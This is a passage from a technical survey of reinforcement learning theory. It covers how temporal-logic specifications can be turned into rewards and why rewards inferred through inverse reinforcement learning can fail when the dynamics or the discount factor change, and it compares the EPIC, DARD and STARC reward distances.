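A designer who doesn't know which transitions are possible can't list the end components in advance. The general machine (Theorem 12) therefore keeps a record of every product transition that has occurred. At each step, it uses the components that would exist if the recorded transitions were the only possible ones. At the depot it works as follows:

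1. While the robot waits for its first order, the record contains only a loop without deliveries. The reward is 0.
2. An order comes in, the robot delivers it and goes back to waiting. The record now contains a closed loop with a delivery in it.
3. From then on, the robot earns 1 at every step as long as it keeps waiting for orders and delivering them. It earns this even in the long gaps between orders.

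Waiting therefore has a limit average of 1 whenever orders are possible. If orders never come, the record never contains a delivery at the depot, and waiting scores 0. Crossing straight to the market scores 0.9. The same machine gives the better choice the higher score in both cases, without containing any probabilities.

The record can be misleading for a while. If the market closes for good with probability 0.001 per step, the robot earns 1 per step while it is open, because the record contains no transition out of the loop. When the market closes, that transition is added to the record and the reward stops. The rewards earned before then don't affect the limit average. If the robot keeps earning 1 forever, then with probability 1 it has seen every possible result of the actions it keeps taking, so the component is genuine.

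If the robot departs from a prescribed action by a transition already on record, the reward drops to 0, but the reward can resume once the robot discovers a new transition. This matters because the prescribed actions may change as the record grows.

Le and colleagues prove that, with this machine, no policy's limit average exceeds its probability of satisfying the formula. They also prove that for every policy, there is another, possibly the same one, whose limit average is at least the first policy's probability of satisfying the formula. The maximum average therefore equals the maximum probability, and any policy that achieves the maximum average is optimal for the formula. A policy whose average is within ε of the maximum is also within ε of optimal for the formula.

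However, the machine doesn't preserve the ordering of policies. A robot that tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to wait or rest still makes infinitely many deliveries with probability 1. But it keeps departing from the prescribed action and eventually has nothing new to discover, so its limit average is 0. A robot that crosses to the market scores higher, even though it risks falling into the ditch.

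The construction uses the states, the actions, the transition labels and the automaton, which is why it does not contradict Theorem 3. After a long series of steps without deliveries, a machine that reads only labels cannot distinguish a long circuit from a dead end. The machine of Le and colleagues also reads the states, so it can record the whole circuit in a single lap.

The drawback is the machine's size. The depot example has four environment states (depot, order in hand, market and ditch), three actions and two automaton states. That allows 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 96 conceivable product transitions, and therefore 2⁹⁶ possible records. A single run passes through at most 97 records, because the record only grows, but a learner that treats each record as a separate state has to relearn what to do every time the record changes.

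### What each kind of reward can express

The table gives the formulas for which a translation always exists. In the last column, the reward itself can depend on labels alone.

| Reward | Designer knows the transition probabilities | Designer knows only states, actions and labels | Designer knows only labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov, discounted | Reachability and safety, but not every formula | Not even reachability | Not even reachability |
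| Markov, limit average | Not even reachability | Not even reachability | Not even reachability |
| Reward machine, discounted | Every LTL formula | Not even reachability | Not even reachability |
| Reward machine, limit average | Every LTL formula | Every LTL formula | Reachability and safety, but not □◇b |

Discounted reward machines can express every formula when the designer knows the transition probabilities, because the formula's automaton supplies all the memory an optimal policy needs. The designer computes such a policy and penalises departures from it, as with a Markov reward.

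Discounted rewards still fail if we know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Suppose the ferry can sink, so that the robot gets across with probability p′ if it takes the ferry and p if it jumps. It should take the ferry exactly when p′ is above p. If the ferry is rare enough, choosing it has almost the same discounted return, W, whatever p′ is. For the robot to take the ferry when p = 0.8 and p′ = 0.9, W must be at least the return from jumping at p = 0.8. For it to jump when p = 0.2 and p′ = 0.1, W must be at most the return from jumping at p = 0.2. Jumping would then have to be worth at least as much at p = 0.2 as at p = 0.8. But when p′ = 0.5, the robot should jump at p = 0.8 and not at p = 0.2, so jumping must be worth more at p = 0.8.

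### Changing the environment

So far the designer has looked for a reward while keeping the environment fixed. Alur and colleagues also consider sampling-based reductions, in which the designer replaces the environment with a modified one and translates the resulting policy back. The modified environment can have extra memory, actions and coin tosses, but a simulator of the original environment must be enough to simulate it, without knowledge of the transition probabilities. In a step-wise reduction, each step of the modified environment uses at most one step of the original.

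The simplest example is the product of an environment and a reward machine. The reward is Markov in this product. To simulate a step in the product, we take a step in the original environment and update the machine. A policy for the product becomes a policy with memory in the original environment.

Another reduction replaces multiple discount factors with one. Suppose some states have a discount factor of 0.99 and others 0.9. We can use 0.99 everywhere if each step from a 0.9 state ends the run with probability 1/11, since 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9. Multiplying the rewards for the surviving steps by 1.1 makes up for the rewards lost to early endings. The probability of ending is fixed, so the reduction works under any dynamics.

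Alur and colleagues asked whether a step-wise reduction from LTL to rewards could be independent of the transition probabilities. Building Le and colleagues' machine and then taking its product with the environment is such a reduction, and it yields a Markov reward with a limit-average objective.

The ferry example shows that a discounted reward can't take its place if the modified environment is finite. A finite discounted problem has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and at least one of them is always optimal. One of these policies must therefore be optimal for values of q below 1 but arbitrarily close to it. Discounted values change continuously with the probabilities, so this policy is also optimal at q = 1. But after translation back to the original environment, it would have to wait for the ferry when q is just below 1 and jump when q is exactly 1, which is impossible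 because the translation doesn't depend on q. Alur and colleagues prove a related result for reductions that must also translate nearly optimal policies into nearly optimal ones (Theorem 8).

### Automata that are good for MDPs

Most practical methods turn the formula into an automaton, take its product with the environment, and attach rewards to the automaton's accepting states or transitions. The automaton is often a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. Büchi automata can be nondeterministic, meaning they may have several possible next states for the same label. Such an automaton then accepts a run if some sequence of choices leads to acceptance.

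In the product, the robot makes these choices along with its own actions, before it knows what will happen. Suppose the formula is ◇far ∨ ◇ditch, and the automaton has to commit at the start to one of the two halves. A robot that crosses the road reaches the far side with probability 0.8 and otherwise lands in the ditch, so it is certain to satisfy the formula. But if it commits to "far", the automaton accepts with probability only 0.8. Now suppose there is also a detour that reaches the far side with probability 0.9 and otherwise circles forever. The product ranks the detour above crossing, even though the detour is less likely to satisfy the formula.

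A Büchi automaton is good for MDPs (Markov decision processes, here environments with their labels) if, in every environment and from every starting state, the best probability of acceptance in the product equals the best probability of satisfying the specification. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, attribute to Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) this definition and the result that every ω-regular condition has such an automaton. A common kind is the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which is deterministic once it enters its accepting part.

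The definition quantifies over all environments, so the designer can build the automaton without knowing the dynamics. The next step, turning the automaton's acceptance condition into a reward, is the difficult one.

### Thresholds that depend on the dynamics

Alur and colleagues report that Hahn and colleagues (2019) turn acceptance into a reachability task. Each time a run reaches an accepting state, it ends in success with probability 1 − λ. A run that keeps reaching accepting states therefore succeeds with probability 1, but one that reaches only a few also has some chance of success, so λ has to be close to 1.

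How close depends on the dynamics. Suppose the robot can either cross to the market, as before, or go to a fair. At the fair it makes a delivery at every step, but after each step the fair remains open only with probability q, and once it closes there are no more deliveries. The fair never satisfies □◇delivery. Under the construction, crossing succeeds with probability 0.9, and the fair with probability

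(1 − λ)/(1 − λq).

At λ = 0.99, this is 0.50 for q = 0.99 and 0.91 for q = 0.999. The robot therefore goes to the fair if the fair is likely to last long enough. For any q below 1, a λ above 0.1/(1 − 0.9q) gives the right choice, but this bound approaches 1 as q approaches 1. Alur and colleagues note that practitioners set λ to a large default value.

Alur and colleagues also report that Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) use two discount factors. Accepting states have a reward of 1 − γ₁ and a discount factor of γ₁, so a run that is always in accepting states has a return of exactly 1. Other states have a reward of 0 and a larger discount factor, γ₂, so delays between accepting states reduce the return only slightly. The construction is correct when the discounting is weak enough, but how weak it must be again depends on the transition probabilities.

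More recent guarantees have the same form. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves, under an assumption about the product, that a suitable discount factor and upper bound on the rewards exist. The theorem takes the product as given, so the suitable values can differ between environments.

Kazemi and colleagues avoid discounting, but their method has a threshold too. They want a robot to learn in one unbroken run, without anyone returning it to the start, so they restrict both the environment and the specification. The environment must be communicating, meaning that the robot can get from any state to any other. The specification must be an absolute liveness property, meaning that a run that satisfies it still does after any finite beginning is added. The formula □◇delivery qualifies, but □¬ditch doesn't.

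Even in a communicating environment, the automaton can get stuck in a state from which it will never accept. Kazemi and colleagues therefore let the robot reset the automaton to its initial state. Accepting transitions give a reward of 1, resets give a negative reward c, and everything else gives 0. If c is low enough, every stationary deterministic policy on the product that maximises the average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification (Lemma 4.4).

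The size of c matters for a formula such as ◇□a ∨ □◇b, "eventually stay in room A forever, or visit room B infinitely often". Suppose a robot can visit B once every 10 steps, which satisfies the formula and earns an average reward of 0.1 per step. In room A it earns 1 per step, but at each step it slips out with probability 0.001 and then has to reset. With c = −10, a robot that keeps returning to A earns about 0.99 per step, although it satisfies neither half of the formula. The penalty has to be about 900 before visiting B becomes the better policy, or about 9,000 if the robot slips a tenth as often.

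The proof of the lemma gives a sufficient penalty of 1/p_min, where p_min is a lower bound on the long-run reset frequency of policies that keep resetting forever. Calculating p_min requires the transition probabilities, so the convergence theorem assumes "a suitable value of c". The restriction on policies also matters. For the formula ◇□a, a robot with unlimited memory could stay in A for one step and reset, then for two steps and reset, then three, and so on. Its resets become so rare that its average reward is the same as if it had stayed in A forever, but the automaton's run is not accepting.

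In return, Differential Q-learning, a standard algorithm for average rewards, is guaranteed to converge when run on the product. Kazemi and colleagues found their method more effective for unbroken learning than discounting-based methods in experiments on communicating environments. These experiments were favourable to their method because the environments and specifications met its assumptions. The method of Le and colleagues needs neither restriction and has no penalty to set, but its machines can be exponentially large, and the products are generally not communicating.

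### What a learner can be promised

Even with a translation that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, the robot must still find an optimal policy by trial and error. For discounted rewards, some algorithms have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. With high probability, the number of times such an algorithm proposes a policy that is worse than optimal by more than a chosen margin stays below a bound. The bound depends on the size of the problem, the margin and the desired confidence, but not on the transition probabilities.

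Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has this guarantee for safety formulas (Theorem 9), and the ferry example shows the difficulty for reachability. The robot should jump if q = 1 but wait if q = 0.999999. If it waits 1,000 steps in the second case, it still has a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing no ferry, which is what it would always see in the first. Waiting longer helps, but for any fixed number of steps, some q below 1 is so close to 1 that the robot can hardly tell the two cases apart. Changing the reward can't remove this obstacle, because it comes from the task itself.

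Le and colleagues show that learning in the limit is still possible. Their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems, using in round k a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, an accuracy of 1/k and a failure probability of at most 1/k². The failure probabilities add up to at most about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. The discount factor eventually passes the threshold the environment requires, and from some round on every policy the algorithm returns is optimal for the limit average. When applied to the product of the environment and their reward machine, the algorithm learns optimal policies for every LTL formula.

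The algorithm gives no sign of when this has happened. In the river example, the discount factor is high enough only after round 901 if q = 0.99, and after round 9,001 if q = 0.999. Someone who doesn't know q can't tell whether the current policy is the final one.

### Operators that expire

Littman and colleagues change the specification language instead, so that finite experience is enough. In their geometric linear temporal logic, each temporal operator expires with probability e at each step. (They use μ, which is the probability of continuing in their text but the probability of expiring in their tables.) The formula ◇ₑgoal means that the robot reaches the goal before the operator expires, and □ₑgood means that the robot stays in good states until the operator expires.

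This removes the sudden jumps that make ordinary LTL hard to learn. Suppose a robot starts in a good state and stays there with probability p at each step. Under □good, its probability of success is 1 if p = 1 and 0 if p is even slightly lower. Under □ₑgood, if the operator can expire after each check, the probability is

e/(1 − (1 − e)p).

With e = 0.1, this is 1 at p = 1, 0.991 at p = 0.999 and 0.917 at p = 0.99. A small error in the robot's estimate of p therefore causes only a small error in its estimate of success.

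Littman and colleagues turn a formula into a reward by building a specification MDP, a small process whose states track progress through the formula, with two final states, "accept" and "reject". Its transitions depend on the labels and on coin tosses that decide whether each operator expires. They combine it with the environment and give a reward of 1 for reaching "accept". The expected reward is then the probability of satisfying the geometric formula, whatever the environment's dynamics. In one example, a robot in a grid of coloured cells has to reach a red cell without touching a blue one and then reach a green cell. Combining the 25 grid states with the formula gives 98 states. When blue cells form a barrier between red and green, the robot goes round the barrier to reach red and then straight through it to green, because the ban on blue ends once it reaches red.

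The same method handles the slip example. Under the formula ¬bad Uₑ goal, a₂ is better than a₁ for every slip probability below 1. The paper says once that the robot will take a₁, but its analysis of the example implies a₂.

A formula with expiring operators is a different task from the original, though, because it favours policies that succeed quickly. In the river example, ◇ₑacross with e = 0.01 gives the same comparison as a discount factor of 0.99, so the robot takes the ferry at q = 0.5 and jumps at q = 0.99. If the designer meant "however long it takes", jumping is the wrong choice, and every fixed e leads to it when the ferry is rare enough. But an operator with e = 0.01 lasts 100 steps on average. If the designer wants a time limit of about that length, the robot is right to jump, because a ferry that takes 100 steps on average will often come too late.

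## Why can a reward inferred in one environment fail in another?

So far the designer has had to find a reward for a known task, but demonstrating a task is often easier than writing a reward for it. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert performs the task and an algorithm infers a reward function from the expert's behavior. A robot that only had to repeat the task in the same environment could copy the expert's actions, so a common reason for inferring a reward is to use it in a different environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives the example of inferring a reward from a car's driving in one city and using it to train another car in another city.

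Even an algorithm that makes no mistakes can infer a reward that explains everything the expert does in the first environment but leads to the wrong behaviour in the second.

### What an expert's behaviour reveals

The algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the expert's policy depends on the reward. In their paper on partial identifiability, Skalse and Abate analyse the three most common ones:

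- The expert is optimal.
- The expert is Boltzmann-rational, choosing action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards. Better actions are more likely, and a larger β means fewer mistakes.
- The expert maximises causal entropy, which means the expected return plus a bonus for randomness at every step. Such an expert tends to avoid plans that one slip would ruin, like a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several connections.

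Suppose an expert needs a spare part. Action a is to search a shelf, which is stocked (x) or empty (y) with probability 0.5 each. Action b is to order the part, which always gives a reward of 0.6. The run ends after either action. Searching could be rewarded in two ways. The outcome reward is 1 at x and 0 at y, while the flat reward is 0.5 at both.

| Reward | Value of a if x has probability 0.5 | Value of a if x has probability 0.9 | Value of b |
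|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

At first, an optimal expert orders the part under either reward. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 10 orders it 73 per cent of the time under both. Watching the expert for longer doesn't help tell the rewards apart, because both lead to exactly the same behaviour.

Now someone restocks the shelf more often, so x has probability 0.9. If the outcome reward is the true one, the robot should search. But if the algorithm returned the flat reward, the robot keeps ordering parts and gets 0.6 instead of 0.9.

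### Changes that keep the ordering of policies

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which rewards are interchangeable in one environment. Under given transition dynamics T and a given discount factor γ, two rewards order all policies alike if and only if we can turn one into the other by combining three kinds of change (Theorem 26):

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
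- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number.
- S'-redistribution changes the rewards for different next states in any way that keeps their average under T the same, for each state and action.

Potential shaping works because the extra terms cancel along a run:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

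All runs from the same starting state therefore gain or lose the same amount, regardless of the robot's actions or the dynamics. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

S'-redistribution doesn't change a policy's value because, as with the parcel rewards, the value depends only on the average reward over next states. The outcome and flat rewards have the same average while x has probability 0.5, but different averages once that probability changes. The altered roadside reward, which took 5 from successful crossings and added 20 to failed ones, was also an S'-redistribution, but only while crossing succeeded with probability 0.8.

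Transitions with probability 0 don't affect the average reward, so S'-redistribution can change their rewards by any amount. On a road where crossing always succeeds, a reward function could assign 1,000 to landing in the ditch and still explain the expert's behaviour perfectly. A robot using this reward function would have a strong incentive to cross an icy road, where it could slip into the ditch.

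An algorithm that is given β can work out the scale of the rewards from the expert's noise, which it can't do from the ordering of policies. If we double the rewards in the shelf example, the Boltzmann-rational expert orders the part 88 per cent of the time instead of 73. But Skalse and Abate prove that the other two kinds of change, potential shaping and S'-redistribution, can't be detected from the policy of a Boltzmann-rational expert or of one who maximises causal entropy. The rewards that fit either expert's policy are exactly those that differ from the true one by these two changes.

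An optimal expert reveals less because its behaviour never shows how the rejected actions compare with one another. The rewards that fit its behaviour are those with the same optimal policies, and they can rank the other policies differently.

Ambiguity in the inferred reward causes no problems if the robot works in the expert's environment and needs only the information that the expert's behaviour reveals. With a noisy expert of either kind, every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all policies correctly in that environment. With an optimal expert, every reward that fits has the right optimal policies, provided that the algorithm knows every action the expert considers optimal. These guarantees assume that the algorithm has the correct model of the expert's behaviour and unlimited data.

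### Requiring agreement under all dynamics

Potential shaping and positive scaling preserve the ordering of policies under any transition dynamics T, but S'-redistribution generally doesn't. The class of equivalent rewards is therefore smaller when they must produce the same ordering under every T.

Two rewards can be required to agree on every comparison between probability distributions over runs from the same starting state, including distributions that no environment could produce. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards meet this strong requirement if and only if they differ by potential shaping and positive scaling alone (Proposition 86).

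It is slightly easier for two rewards to order policies the same way under every transition function T. Suppose that taking action a₁ in state s₁ leads either back to s₁ or to s₂. One reward gives 1 for returning to s₁ and 0.5 for moving to s₂, the other gives 0.5 and 1, and both give 0 for all other transitions. The expected reward for taking a₁ in s₁ is then positive under both, whatever the transition probabilities are. Both rewards therefore rank policies by how often they take a₁ in s₁, with later steps counting for less, even though shaping and scaling can't turn one reward into the other. The two rewards would rank a guaranteed return to s₁ and a guaranteed move to s₂ differently, but a₁ has fixed transition probabilities in any single environment, so no policy can choose between the two.

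The best-known result on potential shaping asks a related question. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, consider a designer who adds a bonus F(s, a, s') to a reward R to speed up learning, and who wants the robot to learn a policy that is still optimal for R. They fix the states, the actions, the discount factor and F, and prove two things:

- If F is potential shaping, then for every T and every R, the rewards R and R + F have the same optimal policies.
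- If F is not potential shaping, then there are some T and some R for which no optimal policy for R + F is optimal for R.

The second part holds because a bonus F that isn't potential shaping must have different discounted totals on some pair of routes with the same start and end states. Suppose the first route collects Δ more bonus than the second. We can choose dynamics in which the robot picks one of these two routes, and a reward R that makes the second route worth Δ/2 more than the first. The second route is then better under R, and the first is better under R + F.

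The theorem lets T and R depend on F, so it doesn't imply that every other bonus is harmful in every environment or for every reward. Changing the outcome reward into the flat one adds a bonus of −0.5 at x and 0.5 at y. This bonus isn't potential shaping, but it is harmless for any R when x has probability 0.5. It becomes harmful with the outcome reward when x has probability 0.9.

The choice of R matters as well as T. In the example with s₁ and s₂, the two rewards differ by a bonus of −0.5 for returning to s₁ and 0.5 for moving to s₂. Adding this bonus to the first reward is harmless under every T. But suppose instead that R gives 0.25 for taking a second action, a₂, in s₁ and nothing else, and that both actions lead to s₂, where the robot stays. Then a₂ is better under R, but a₁ is better once we add the bonus.

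The theorem is about bonuses that are safe to add to every reward. Two particular rewards can agree under all dynamics without differing by such a bonus, so Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) slightly overstate the theorem in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* when they summarise it as showing that, without prior knowledge of the environment, only rewards that differ by potential shaping are equivalent.

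### Shaping inside a state-action reward

Considering only rewards R(s, a) that don't depend on the next state removes the ambiguity from S'-redistribution, but it only works if the true reward has this form too. Two different rewards of this form can't differ by S'-redistribution alone, because each already equals its average over next states. In the shelf example, this restriction would leave the flat reward as the only candidate for searching, up to shaping, and that reward would be wrong.

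Even then, potential shaping can cause the problem that S'-redistribution caused before. The shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on the next state, so an algorithm that returns a state-action reward can only include its average,

R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s' | s, a) Φ(s') − Φ(s), summing over s'.

The reward now includes a term that depends on the dynamics of the first environment. If those dynamics are deterministic, each action from a given state leads to only one next state, so the term looks like a bonus or penalty for the action itself.

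Take the corridor in the two buildings again, where left leads to the goal and right to a dead end in the first building, and the reverse in the second. The robot stays where it ends up. The true reward is 1 for each step that starts at the goal and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. In the first building, the goal is worth 10, the corridor 9 and the dead end 0. Using these values as the potential Φ gives the following state-action reward:

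| State and action | True reward | Shaping term in the first building | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, left | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Corridor, right | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 | −9 |
| Goal, either action | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Dead end, either action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first building, both rewards make left better than right by 9, so they explain the expert's behaviour equally well. In the second building, the true reward makes right better by 9, but the inferred reward still subtracts 9 for going right. So the robot goes left into the dead end and gets no reward.

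The shaped reward fails because averaging removed its dependence on the next state. If it had kept that dependence, it would give a penalty of 9 for moving from the corridor to the dead end, whichever action led there, and would work in both buildings.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a lemma of Fu and colleagues (2018), which shows that a reward fitting the expert's behaviour can differ from the true reward by a shaping term that depends on the transition dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe this dependence geometrically. The shaping terms form a subspace of the state-action rewards, and the subspace changes with the dynamics.

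An expert's behaviour may reveal little about its reward, as in an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour with two states and two actions. Whatever the expert does, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 and state 1 with probability 0.25. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The expert therefore has no reason to favour either action, and the opposite reward, −1 in state 1, explains its behaviour equally well.

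Now suppose the robot can choose whether to stay in state 1, and always returns there one step after leaving. With γ = 0.9, an optimal robot that starts in state 1 stays there and gets a true return of 10. A robot that maximises the opposite reward leaves at every chance and gets about 5.3. (This calculation leaves out the entropy bonus in their version.)

### Theorem 52 and small changes in the dynamics

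Suppose a behavioural model produces the same behaviour for any two rewards that differ by S'-redistribution under T₁. Skalse and Abate prove (Theorem 52) that for every T₂ different from T₁, there are two rewards that produce the same behaviour under T₁ but have different optimal policies under T₂.

The idea is the same as in the shelf example. If T₁ and T₂ differ, they give different probabilities of the next state for some state s and action a. We can then find bonuses and penalties for the next states that average to 0 under T₁ but not under T₂. Adding any multiple of them to the true reward leaves the expert's behaviour under T₁ unchanged. Under T₂, a large enough multiple makes a either the best or the worst action in s, depending on the multiple's sign.

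This explains why even a tiny change in the dynamics is enough. Suppose the probability of x rises only from 0.5 to 0.51. Any reward that pays u at x and 1 − u at y gives searching an average of 0.5 in the first environment, so it fits the expert's behaviour. In the second environment, searching is worth

0.51u + 0.49(1 − u) = 0.49 + 0.02u.

Under the true outcome reward, u is 1 and searching is worth 0.51, so the robot should still order the part. If the inferred reward is 10 at x and −9 at y, searching seems to be worth 0.69, and the robot searches. If the inferred reward is −10 at x and 11 at y, searching seems to be worth 0.29, and the robot orders the part.

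A stronger version, Theorem 53, shows how far apart such rewards can be. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is 0 when two rewards order all policies the same way in an environment and 1 when they order them in exactly opposite ways. For any expert policy, the set of rewards that produce that policy under T₁ contains pairs whose distance under T₂ is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1, however similar T₂ is to T₁.

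They illustrate the theorem with a grid that wraps round at the edges. In the first environment the floor is slippery. A robot that tries to go right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. In the second environment the robot always moves as intended. Here are two rewards that have the effect they describe:

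| Direction of the actual move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right, up or down | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left, up or down | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, both rewards give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or down. Under the second reward, the average for right is (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. No behaviour on that floor can therefore distinguish the two rewards. The dry floor has no diagonal moves, so going right is best under the first reward and going left is best under the second.

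### What the theorem assumes

The condition on the behavioural model is mild, and all three standard models meet it. S'-redistribution doesn't change the value of any policy, so it can't affect an expert whose choices depend only on values. A risk-averse expert might not meet the condition, because the amount received for searching the shelf varies under the outcome reward but is fixed under the flat one. Such an expert might search less often under the outcome reward, and the algorithm could then distinguish the two rewards.

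The theorem also needs a wide range of possible rewards, including ones that depend on the next state, and its proof uses rewards of any size. If we know that the rewards at x and y are between 0 and 1, searching is worth between 0.49 and 0.51 after the small change, and ordering the part remains the best choice under every reward that fits. But limiting the size of rewards doesn't remove the problem. If ordering were worth 0.505, the outcome and flat rewards would still lead to different choices, although the wrong choice would lose only 0.005.

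The theorem does not predict how often an inferred reward will fail. It proves that some rewards that fit the expert's behaviour have the wrong optimal policies, but the algorithm may not choose one of those. Skalse and Abate suggest that an algorithm that prefers simple rewards could do well with high probability if the true reward is likely to be simple, but they leave a detailed analysis to future work. In the shelf example, a preference for simple rewards doesn't help much on its own, because the flat reward is at least as simple as the outcome reward.

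The algorithm observes behaviour under only one set of dynamics, and in the theorem it already has the expert's exact policy for that environment. More demonstrations in the same environment therefore can't help, but demonstrations in different environments can.

### A different discount factor, or the wrong dynamics

Potential shaping is harmless under all dynamics, but only if the discount factor stays the same. Theorem 54 is the counterpart of Theorem 52 for a change in the discount factor from γ₁ to γ₂ while the dynamics stay the same. If potential shaping with γ₁ doesn't change a behavioural model's output, there are two rewards that produce the same behaviour with γ₁ but have different optimal policies with γ₂. The only condition on the environment is that, in at least one state, the choice of action affects the probabilities of the next state. By Theorem 55, the distance between such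 rewards can again be 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

Skalse and Abate give an example with two routes from s₀ to s₂, one direct and one through s₁. The true reward is 1 for the direct step and 0 for both steps of the detour. Potential shaping with Φ(s₁) = 100 and a discount factor of γ₁ = 0.9 adds 90 to the reward for the step to s₁ and subtracts 100 from the reward for the step from s₁ to s₂. With this discount factor, the detour is still worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. If the discount factor falls to 0.88, the detour is worth 90 − 0.88 × 100 = 2 and seems better than the direct route, which is worth 1.

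This matters in practice because engineers often choose the discount factor to make training easier, and an expert's own discount factor is hard to know.

An inferred reward can also fail in the expert's own environment if the algorithm inferred it using the wrong dynamics. Suppose x has probability 0.5, but the algorithm uses 0.51. The expert's behaviour shows that searching is worth 0.5. A reward of −10 at x and about 11.43 at y fits that value, since 0.51 × (−10) + 0.49 × 11.43 is about 0.5. But at the real probability, this reward makes searching worth about 0.71, so the robot searches even though the expert preferred to order the part.

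Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result (Theorem 62). If S'-redistribution doesn't change the behaviour the model predicts, and the algorithm assumes the wrong dynamics, then there are no dynamics under which the inferred reward is guaranteed to have the right optimal policies. They prove the same for a wrong discount factor, again provided that actions make a difference somewhere (Theorem 63). By contrast, a wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational expert only changes the scale of the inferred reward, which doesn't affect its optimal policies.

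### Measuring the distance between rewards

In experiments, researchers often know the true reward and want to measure how close an inferred reward is to it. They can train a policy on the inferred reward and score it under the true one. But as Wulfe and colleagues point out, a poor score may be due to a bad reward or to bad training. Measuring the distance between the two rewards directly avoids this ambiguity, but researchers must then decide whether the distance should depend on the environment's dynamics.

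Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It doesn't use the dynamics. The first stage removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

In the expectation, S and S' are independent samples from one distribution over states, and A is a sample from a distribution over actions. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the first average contributes −γΦ(s') and the second contributes Φ(s), which together cancel the shaping term. The terms that depend on the average of Φ also cancel.

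The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, and the EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 if the adjusted rewards are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are perfectly opposed. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so neither kind of change that is safe under all dynamics affects the EPIC distance.

If the chosen distribution covers all transitions, EPIC gives the outcome and flat rewards a positive distance, even though they are interchangeable while x has probability 0.5. This is the right result for a robot that may move to an environment where that probability is different. Gleave and colleagues found that the EPIC distance between learned and true rewards predicted how well the resulting policies performed, even in environments not used to learn the reward.

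However, S and S' are independent, so EPIC has to evaluate rewards on transitions that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward isn't trained on these transitions, so its values for them may be arbitrary. Wulfe and colleagues found that the resulting errors can make EPIC ineffective at comparing learned rewards.

Their alternative is DARD, or Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, which uses a model of the transition dynamics. It replaces the first stage with

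C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')],

where S' comes from T(· | s, A) and S'' from T(· | s', A). This also cancels potential shaping, but nearly all the transitions it uses are possible ones. (The last term can still pair two states that aren't connected.) In simulations of several agents navigating and of a robotic arm, DARD predicted the performance of policies trained on learned rewards better than EPIC did. Wulfe and colleagues recommend it for physical environments where the dynamics are unlikely to change much between learning and use.

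Ignoring the dynamics also weakens EPIC's guarantees. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of the same type as EPIC is sound. A distance is sound if a small value guarantees a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. For example, suppose x has probability 0.5, one reward gives 1,000.5 at x and −999.5 at y, and another gives 1,000.7 at x and −999.3 at y. Searching is worth 0.5 under the first reward and 0.7 under the second, so it beats ordering the part for 0.6 only under the second reward. But the two rewards are almost perfectly correlated, so their EPIC distance is close to 0. Gleave and colleagues proved a bound on the loss, but it grows with the size of the rewards, so it doesn't rule out a loss of 0.1 when the rewards are around 1,000 in size.

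The distance in Theorem 53 is one of the STARC metrics, which fix this problem by removing S'-redistribution as well as shaping and scale. DARD uses the dynamics but doesn't remove S'-redistribution.

| Distance | Uses the transition dynamics | Changes that it ignores | Outcome and flat rewards while x has probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | No | Shaping and scaling | Different |
| DARD | Yes | Shaping and scaling | Different |
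| STARC | Yes | Shaping, scaling and S'-redistribution | Identical |

A STARC distance of 0 means that two rewards order all policies alike under one T, so we have to recalculate it whenever T changes. The distance between the outcome and flat rewards jumps from 0 to 1 when the probability of x rises to 0.9. We don't have to recalculate EPIC when T changes, but using it to assess a reward for any dynamics requires the reward's values on transitions that may never have occurred in training.

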